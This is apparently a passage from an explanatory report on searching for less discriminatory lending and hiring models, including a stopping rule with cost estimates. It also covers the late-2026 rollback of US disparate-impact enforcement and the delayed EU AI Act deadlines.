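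Because of model multiplicity, such an alternative may be easy to find. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, an equally good but less discriminatory one almost always exists. They want companies in housing, employment and credit to have a duty to search for it. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) reverse Perrone's constraint to suit this test, setting firm limits on the model's errors and minimising the gap within them.

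But scores on existing data are not enough to show that a model is a real alternative. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid their loans, and everyone who applies afterwards. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Ordinary models that memorise their training data differ from this rule only in degree. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts need a standard for judging whether an alternative is reasonable, which should consider whether it is much more complicated than the original.

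### When to stop searching

Sceptics of a duty to search for fairer models object that the search could go on for ever, since one more model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. A company trains models repeatedly with the same random procedure, considers only those accurate enough to use, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It stops when the expected benefit of another model is less than the cost of training it.

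The expected benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After 60 independent models, the next one beats them all about 1.6% of the time. But a company that has been unlucky so far has a better chance than that, so the rule uses a cautious upper limit. After $t$ models, with an accepted risk $\delta$ of being wrong, the limit on the chance of improvement is:

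$$\bar{p}_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

Without further assumptions, the rule also allows that any improvement could remove the whole gap. The table shows the result for a risk of 5% and a company whose best model so far has a gap of 10 points.

| Models trained | Upper limit on the chance of improvement | Upper limit on the expected gain from the next model |
|---|---|---|
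| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.8% | 0.18 points |

Actual gains were much smaller when Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The best and worst models often differed by about 20 points in the gap between groups, but usually by less than 5 in accuracy. The search found most of the improvement quickly, however. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule generally kept the search going for tens of models longer than necessary, and for longer still on the mortgage data.

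This caution costs almost nothing for small models. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting computers to train their roughly four million models would cost about $165. Commercial lenders may have millions of records, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably leaves less variation between models to exploit.

A more important limitation for optimisation loops is that the rule assumes each model is independent of earlier results, while a Bayesian tuner or an AI agent uses those results to decide what to try next. Hays and colleagues say that covering such searches would probably need new mathematics. The rule also covers only one training procedure, so even when it shows that more retraining is pointless, a company might still find a fairer model by collecting better data or choosing different features.

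### The law in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped pressing companies to look for less discriminatory models. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was telling lenders to do this. It has since removed the ban on lending practices that have an unjustified discriminatory effect from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn this and two related changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. The headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* indicates that this was the second lawsuit over the new rules.

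Other agencies have done the same. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on hiring and has sent the proposal to the White House for review. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics used to check its hiring models.

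Agencies can't repeal the discrimination statutes, and private plaintiffs can also sue under them. A company may therefore still want evidence that it searched properly, but it is less likely to have to show that evidence to a federal regulator.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment moved the main deadline for these systems back by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for others to August 2028. The duties to manage risks, check the data and provide human oversight have not changed. A company that adapts another firm's AI system for a high-risk use can also become responsible for the supplier's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

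Even some people who think the Act is too strict criticise the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mostly postponed them instead of fixing them.
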